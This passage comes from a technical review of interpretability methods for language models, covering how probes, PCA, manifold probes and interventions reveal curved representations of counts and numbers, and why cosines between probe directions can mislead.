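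A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, it took six principal components to capture 95% of the variance of the means. In the first three components, the means form a curve that resembles a helix.

PCA can produce arches and waves from any smooth ordering, so the plot alone would be weak evidence of a special code. Gurnee and colleagues themselves explain the ripples as what happens when many vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into few dimensions. Their stronger evidence comes from interventions. Deleting the leading components from one early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. They also changed the apparent count in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, by subtracting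 the average hidden state for its true count and adding the average for another count c:

h′ = h − h̄₄₂ + h̄_c.

They did this at three neighbouring layers and adjusted the preceding token to match. Changing only the part within the six-dimensional subspace altered whether the model broke the line. This shows that the subspace affects the decision, but showing that the other five dimensions matter would require a comparison with the linear probe's single direction.

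Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model would need more than one dimension to represent the count. First, on a ray with equal steps, the hidden state for 150 would have to extend 150 times as far as the one for 1, and the normalisation inside a transformer removes much of that difference in length. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without such long vectors. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width, and attention heads compare vectors by their inner product. If count and width had one dimension each, their product would grow with both instead of peaking near the end of the line. With more dimensions, a head can rotate one curve so that a count matches a slightly larger width. They found heads that do this. The highest cosine between probe vectors for count and width was about 0.25 in the residual stream and nearly 1 after one head's transformation.

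### Other ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar tested whether similar curves appear for other quantities in their two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the range across the three models. Scores are test accuracy, except for order of magnitude, which is scored by R². The last column gives the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance of the value means.

| Quantity | Best probe score | Components for 90% |
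|---|---|---|
| Column of a table | 0.98–1.00 | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 0.53–0.57 | 1 |
| Row of a table | 0.75–0.82 | 1–4 |
| Indentation of code | 0.94–0.95 | 2–3 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

The probe scores do not predict how many dimensions a quantity takes up. Indentation is easy to read but takes up two or three dimensions, while bracket depth has a low score but a single dominant component, which mostly separates depth 0 from the rest. Bassi and Tomar suggest that a quantity forms a simple curve when the model can compute it from the current token, and a more complicated shape when the model has to combine distant tokens or interpret the text.

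Magnitude was the least orderly. Bassi and Tomar also used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many features, with only a few active at a time. In each Gemma model, none of the 20 features that varied most with magnitude rose or fell steadily with it. The numbers came from web text, where the largest orders of magnitude are probably rare, so noise in the means for those values may account for some of the extra components.

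They then took tokens with different values and swapped their hidden states' components along the three leading directions. Probe accuracy fell at least 28 times as much as it did with random directions, in every combination of task and model. This test measures only what a probe can read and, as Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, does not show whether the model's output depends on those directions.

### One direction can be enough for a comparison

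Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curve that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not seem to need when it picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. At layer 13, the hidden states for the first number form this curve in a plot of principal components. The researchers used 128 examples to train a single direction on the outcomes of interventions, then tested it on 400 others.

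In one test, the prompt asked for the larger of 12 and 61. Replacing the component along the direction with its value from a prompt that had 99 in place of 12 made the model answer 12, as if 12 were larger. Such swaps had the intended effect in 94% of test cases. A second training run produced almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99 between the two. For three-digit numbers, the directions from the two runs had a cosine of 0.82, and swaps along them succeeded in 86% and 80% of cases.

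An attention head then copies the first number to the second number's position, where the two occupy nearly perpendicular directions. Twelve neurons in the next two layers contribute to the comparison, and some respond only to certain ranges of numbers. This evidence makes it less likely that the trained direction is an artificial shortcut.

The experiment shows that one direction is sufficient to change the outcome, but not that the model needs it. It also provides little evidence about spacing, because a comparison depends only on which number is larger, so any coordinate that increases with the number would work. Hindupur and colleagues plot the component along their direction against a logarithmic fit, but for numbers from 10 to 99, a straight line explains 93% of the variance of the logarithm.

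Their result is compatible with the line-breaking study, because hidden states can form a curve and still have one coordinate that is enough for a simpler task. Finding the larger of two numbers only requires knowing their order, whereas a line break depends on whether the count is within a few characters of the width.

### Learning the scale with the probe

All the probes so far require someone to choose the target's scale. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes this choice with the Manifold Probe, which learns a function f of the quantity together with the readout weights. It minimises

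Σ_j (f(y_j) − wᵀh_j − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(y)² dy.

The first penalty is the one in ridge regression. The second, based on the second derivative of f, discourages functions that bend sharply. f must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training examples, because otherwise f = 0 and w = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. The method then computes a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on.

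A final step computes an encoding direction for each function, the covariance of the hidden states with f_k(y):

u_k = (1/n) Σ_j (h_j − h̄) f_k(y_j).

The estimated curve is the sum u₁f₁(y) + … + u_K f_K(y). The first step becomes ridge regression if we fix f(y) = y, and LDA with many groups if we give each group its own free value and use no penalties.

The first function, f₁, is the one that the hidden states predict most accurately, which may not be the scale the model uses. In the four-number example, the hidden states predict both x and x² perfectly, so their order is arbitrary. The estimated curve is the same either way, so it is safer to judge spacing by distances along the curve than by the shape of f₁.

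Modell applied the method to Gurnee and Tegmark's data for Llama-2-7B, with 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The most readable function was almost exactly the year, and its R² closely followed that of an ordinary ridge probe. Several other functions were also readable. At layer 16, Modell rotated the first five into functions that each peak in a narrower period, and these roughly separated the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44. For places in the United States, many of the rotated functions picked out individual states. A smooth curve or surface could produce this pattern, but so could separate features for each decade or state.

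To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added 100 times the curve's vector for a target year to the hidden state at the end of a title, then asked for the release date. With a three-dimensional curve, this raised the probability of an answer within two years of the target. The effect was greatest around layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and disappeared by layer 20. Modell compared this with the model without steering, so the experiment does not show whether following the curve works better than moving along one straight direction.

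The method also needs a lot of data, and Modell estimates perhaps tens of thousands of examples for current large models. When fewer are available, Modell suggests reducing the hidden states with PCA. Like the simple working model, the method assumes that nuisance variation is independent of the quantity.

### Helices and separate digits

Two other accounts add circles to a single number line or replace it with them. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Hindupur and colleagues cite, describe numbers on a helix, which combines a steadily rising coordinate with circles. On a circle of period T, the number y has the coordinates cos(2πy/T) and sin(2πy/T), so numbers that differ by T share a position. Levy and Geva, whom Cacioli cites, argue that models represent each digit separately on a circle in base 10.

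A linear probe can do fairly well on such a code. If the digits 0 to 9 lie evenly on one circle, a weighted sum of the two coordinates predicts the digit with an R² of 0.63. If each digit of a four-digit number has its own circle and all digits are equally likely, a probe for the whole number also reaches 0.63, even though the code has no direction dedicated to magnitude. Additional circles with shorter periods would raise the score.

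Zhu and colleagues found causal evidence that Mistral-7B represents digits separately. They asked the model for 5678 + 1234 and replaced the layer-8 hidden state at one digit of the first number with the corresponding state from 9999. Replacing the state at the 6 gave 7212, the answer to 5978 + 1234. A probe at that token reads the value of the number so far, which the replacement would have changed from 56 to 99. If the model had used this value, it would have answered 9978 + 1234, or 11212. The probe therefore read a quantity that the model did not use in this calculation.

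*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used circles as a training target. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered only 36.3% of questions such as "What month is four months after June?" when the number of months ranged up to 95. Todd and colleagues fitted linear probes for the sine and cosine of numbers with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. They then trained the model to move its hidden states closer to ideal circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as with ordinary training on the answers (71.9%).

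However, inserting only the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3%, and inserting a random subspace of the same size had a similarly small effect. Inserting the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Training on the circles therefore helped largely through changes outside them, and a geometric description can fit well but still omit much of what determines the model's answers.

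### Which method supports which claim

To judge spacing, it is best to start by comparing the distances between value means with several candidate scales, controlling for length in tokens. The reverse regression and the principal components of the value means are more informative about shape than a probe's R². Showing that a model uses a curve requires intervening along the curve and comparing the effect with that of intervening along the best single direction.

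| Method | Evidence about spacing | Evidence about a line or curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression or PLS | Whether a weighted sum can reproduce the chosen scale | Little, because a probe can read a curve well |
| Mean differences between neighbouring groups | The length of each step | Whether the steps point the same way |
| LDA with many groups | Separation relative to variation within groups, which differs from distance in the hidden states | Whether one direction or several separate the groups |
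| PCA of value means | Spacing along each component | How many dimensions the means occupy |
| Reverse regression on value means | Which scale best explains the hidden states | Whether adding further functions of the quantity explains more |
| Manifold Probe | Distances along the estimated curve | The estimated curve itself, given enough examples |
| Interchange intervention | Little if the task depends only on order | Whether one direction is sufficient for a particular task |

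## Comparing the angles between probe directions

Papers often compare two probe directions by their cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They take a large cosine as a sign that two quantities share a representation, and a small one as a sign that the model represents them independently. For one quantity probed at two layers, they take a large cosine to mean that the quantity keeps its direction. These conclusions are justified only if both vectors estimate encoding directions, the data do not confound the two quantities, and refitting gives nearly the same vectors. Even then, the angle depends on the choice of coordinates.

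### False angles from each method

Suppose that a hidden state encodes two uncorrelated quantities of variance 1 along a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart. Without noise,

h = (y₁ + 0.5y₂, 0.87y₂).

The output of a probe for y₁ must not depend on y₂, so its weights must be perpendicular to a₂. Likewise, the weights for y₂ must be perpendicular to a₁. The solutions are w₁ = (1, −0.58) and w₂ = (0, 1.15). Their cosine is −0.5, so the readout directions are 120° apart. Someone who compared them would conclude that the quantities are encoded in partly opposite directions, although the cosine between the encoding directions a₁ and a₂ is positive.

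Mean differences give misleading angles when the quantities are correlated in the data. Suppose the encoding directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the correlation is 0.5. When y₁ rises by 1, y₂ rises by 0.5 on average, so the mean difference for y₁ points along (1, 0.5), and the one for y₂ along (0.5, 1). Their cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8, an angle of 37°. Least squares recovers the true angle of 90°, because each coordinate equals one of the quantities. With a correlation of 0.9, the mean differences would be only 6° apart. In data that span centuries, the mean differences for birth year and death year will therefore nearly coincide, however the model encodes them.

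The table adds a case with both problems, and a column in which each coordinate also contains noise of variance 1.

| Angle between encoding directions | Correlation | Mean differences | Least squares, no noise | Least squares, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0 | 60° | 120° | 88° |
| 90° | 0.5 | 37° | 90° | 58° |
| 60° | 0.5 | 22° | 120° | 53° |

With noise, least squares gives the wrong angle in all three cases. A ridge penalty with λ/n = 1 has the same effect on noise-free data, because both add the same amount to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. In the first case, raising λ from zero moves the angle from 120° through 90° towards 60°, so the choice of λ alone can make the two quantities look opposed, independent or similar.

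A regression that predicts the hidden states from both quantities at once gives a better estimate. Its coefficients are a₁ and a₂ in all three cases, apart from sampling error, as long as the remaining nuisance variation is uncorrelated with both quantities. The regression requires both values for every example, and its estimates become noisy if the quantities are almost perfectly correlated.

Similarly, a low cosine between the probes at two layers may mean only that the nuisance variation has changed. In the two-coordinate example used to compare the four methods, flipping the nuisance variation turns the least-squares direction by 87°, even though the encoding direction stays at (1, 0).

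Probes can also read two quantities separately when the cosine between their directions is large. Garg and colleagues start with one vector per feature, all nearly perpendicular. They add a multiple of one shared vector to every encoding direction and the same multiple of another shared vector to every readout direction. If the multiple is 3, any two encoding directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readout directions. The probes still work because each readout direction is nearly perpendicular to the other features' encoding directions. But Garg and colleagues also prove that if no vector is much longer than 1, accurate readout requires the vectors for different features to be nearly perpendicular.

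### The scale of random cosines

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so it would arise by chance less than once in a billion comparisons. It is still poor evidence of a shared representation, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular (84° apart) and only 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

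Near-perpendicular directions are also poor evidence of independence, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. A bound used by Garg and colleagues implies that if 2,800 directions are drawn at random in 4,096 dimensions, there is at least a 99% chance that every pair has a cosine between -0.1 and 0.1. The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that reported findings of language models arranging concepts orthogonally are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and shows that the same results appear even where they should not.

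The value 1/√d assumes that every direction is equally likely. Mean differences, however, tend towards directions in which the hidden states vary most. Two mean differences fitted to independently shuffled labels have cosines with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√P, where P is the participation ratio,

P = (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴,

and s_i² is the variance along principal component i. P equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if a single component has all the variance. For the 64-dimensional satellite vectors studied by Rahman and colleagues, P is 13.3, so the standard deviation is about 0.27 instead of 0.125. For other methods, refitting both probes to shuffled targets gives the appropriate scale.

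### Noise and split-half refitting

A fitted direction is the true direction plus an error. In high dimensions, errors from separate samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true directions. These errors lengthen the fitted vectors but barely change their inner product, so the cosine moves towards zero.

To measure this effect, one can split the examples at random into two halves, fit the same probe to each half and compute the cosine r between the two directions. For two quantities with split-half cosines r₁ and r₂,

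observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂),

where the observed cosine compares the first quantity's direction from one half with the second quantity's direction from the other half. Suppose that r₁ is 0.5, r₂ is 0.4 and the observed cosine is 0.3. The estimated true cosine is then 0.3/√0.2 = 0.67, an angle of 48° instead of 73°. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate steadier. If either r is close to zero, the correction divides by almost nothing and the data cannot determine the angle.

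Said and colleagues' directions for emotional tone were far more reproducible in English than in Yoruba. Split-half cosines of 0.8 for English and 0.2 for Yoruba are within the ranges they found. At those values, the English and Yoruba directions would have an observed cosine of only 0.4 even if the model used the same direction for both languages.

Fitting the probes for the two quantities to different halves of the examples matters because probes fitted to the same examples share some of their errors. If the hidden states contained no information about two targets with a correlation of 0.5, the directions of covariance with those targets, computed from the same examples, would still have a cosine of about 0.5. Applying the same shuffle to both targets preserves their correlation but breaks their link to the hidden states, so the cosine between the refitted directions shows how large this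 effect is.

The correction accounts only for sampling error. Any bias from correlated quantities or the ridge penalty affects the estimates from both halves, so two directions can agree almost perfectly even when both are wrong.

### Stability across seeds and regions

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level state, each with 512 numbers per cell. They fitted linear classifiers for properties of the cells with five random seeds and measured the average cosine between directions for the same property. The average absolute cosine between random directions is 0.035. The table gives results for mazes at the last update.

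| Property of a maze cell | Accuracy, high-level | Cosine across seeds, high-level | Accuracy, low-level | Cosine across seeds, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortest route | 98.6% | 0.77 | 98.9% | 0.84 |
| Passable but off the route | 98.5% | 0.47 | 98.4% | 0.85 |
| Corner | 81.0% | 0.19 | 88.2% | 0.81 |
| Junction | 77.8% | 0.07 | 86.1% | 0.70 |
| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 | 89.5% | 0.22 |

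In the high-level state, the directions of two dead-end probes are as unrelated as two random directions, although the probes are 83.5% accurate. The angle between dead-end and junction directions from different seeds would therefore be close to 90° however the network encodes the two features. In the low-level state, the junction direction is much more reproducible, although accuracy is only modestly higher.

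Rodrigues and Kang fitted probes for whether a Sudoku digit repeats in its row, column or box. Directions for the same property had a cosine of about 0.71 across seeds, while those for different properties had a cosine of 0.95. If the probes' errors were independent, the second cosine could not exceed the first, so the three probes must share errors, probably because they use the same cells and their labels overlap. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that the probes decode a shared direction for rule violations. Comparing a row probe from one seed with a column probe from another would test this more fairly, and a cosine near 0.71 would support it.

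Overlapping labels also explain much of a result from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids. The directions for "this cell changed colour" and "this cell kept its colour" had cosines of −0.78 to −0.92. Since the labels are almost opposites, these values provide little information about the network. The seeds changed only the probes, so none of these figures shows whether retraining the network would produce the same angles.

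Rahman and colleagues fitted local ridge probes to each place's 100 nearest neighbours and measured the cosine between their directions and those of the national probes. It was 0.14 for rainfall, 0.21 for temperature, 0.28 for a vegetation index and 0.36 for elevation, compared with 0.10 for random directions. The local rainfall probes still had a median R² of 0.93.

Rahman and colleagues offer two explanations. The vectors may lie on a curved surface, so that the direction for rainfall changes from place to place, or the local probes may capture relationships between environmental variables that do not hold elsewhere. The fitting procedure may also contribute to the disagreement. Each local probe fits 64 weights to only a hundred examples, and split-half cosines within each neighbourhood would measure how much of the disagreement is sampling error. The penalty λ was 1 at every scale, so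 λ/n was 0.01 for the local probes and far smaller for the national ones. That difference can change a ridge direction even if the encoding stays the same.

### Dependence on coordinates

Rescaling the hidden state's coordinates by different factors also changes the angles. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, weights of (1, 1) on standardised data became (0.1, 10) on the original coordinates. The perpendicular weights (1, −1) become (0.1, −10), so the angle grows from 90° to 179°. Mean differences of (1, 1) and (1, −1) on standardised data become (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), so the angle shrinks from 90° to 1°.

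At the last hidden state, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary in a stronger sense. The model scores each possible next token by the inner product λᵀγ, where λ is the hidden state and γ is the token's output vector. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one can multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every hidden state by A⁻ᵀ, the transposed inverse, without changing any probability:

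(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀγ.

Two models can therefore behave identically even though a pair of encoding directions is 60° apart in one and 90° apart in the other.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, list which measurements each change of coordinates preserves. Only shifts, rotations and uniform scaling preserve cosines, whereas any invertible change preserves the dimension of a subspace and its overlap with another. They also show that the function a model computes does not determine the cosines between two keys or two queries of an attention head, because the head uses only inner products between keys and queries.

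This freedom does not affect the residual stream, where the objection is weaker because each block normalises the length of its input. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, but stretching changes lengths in a way that the other weights generally cannot undo. Yao, Li and Liu accept that the angles in one trained network are facts about that network, but argue that a broader claim requires showing that the angles are stable across seeds and training runs.

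### Inner products based on the model's output

One response is to define angles by their effect on the output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed the causal inner product, which aims to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. For two directions in the space of output vectors, it is

uᵀΣ_γ⁻¹v,

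where Σ_γ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure: rescale the output vectors until they vary equally in every direction, then use the ordinary inner product.

The matching inner product for two shifts a₁ and a₂ of the last hidden state is a₁ᵀΣ_γa₂. A shift a changes each token's score by aᵀγ, so the cosine under this inner product is the correlation, over the vocabulary, between the score changes from the two shifts. This cosine stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

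In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues object that a change in scores is not the same as a change in probabilities, so they measure the distance between hidden states by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions they produce. For small shifts, this replaces Σ_γ with the covariance of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

The angle then depends on the prompt. Suppose there are three tokens. One shift raises the first token's score by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. A second shift raises the first token's score and lowers the third's by the same amount.

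| Probabilities of the three tokens | Angle between the shifts |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 60° |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0° |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 180° |

In the second row, both shifts move probability from the second token to the first. In the third row, one favours the third token and the other favours the second. If nearly all the probability is on one token, the angle is numerically unstable. For steering, Park and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, but an angle computed with that constant would again depend on the coordinates.

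A new inner product can also guarantee the conclusion in advance. Rescaling two directions by their own covariance about zero makes them exactly perpendicular, even if they were 60° apart. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an inner product on hidden states under which the model's basic units are perpendicular by definition, so that inner product cannot be used to test whether they are. The choice of inner product may matter less for some models. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) cites experiments by Park, Choe and Veitch as showing that the ordinary cosine behaves much like the causal inner product in Llama models.

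These output-based measures do not directly apply in middle layers, where the product w₁ᵀa₂ is a useful alternative to a cosine. It gives the change in the first probe's prediction when the second quantity rises by one and the first stays fixed, and it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. It is zero in the 60° example, so the first quantity can be read without interference from the second. To test whether the model itself uses the two quantities separately, one can shift the hidden state along a₁ and check whether answers about the second quantity change, as Heinzerling and Inui did with birth and death years.
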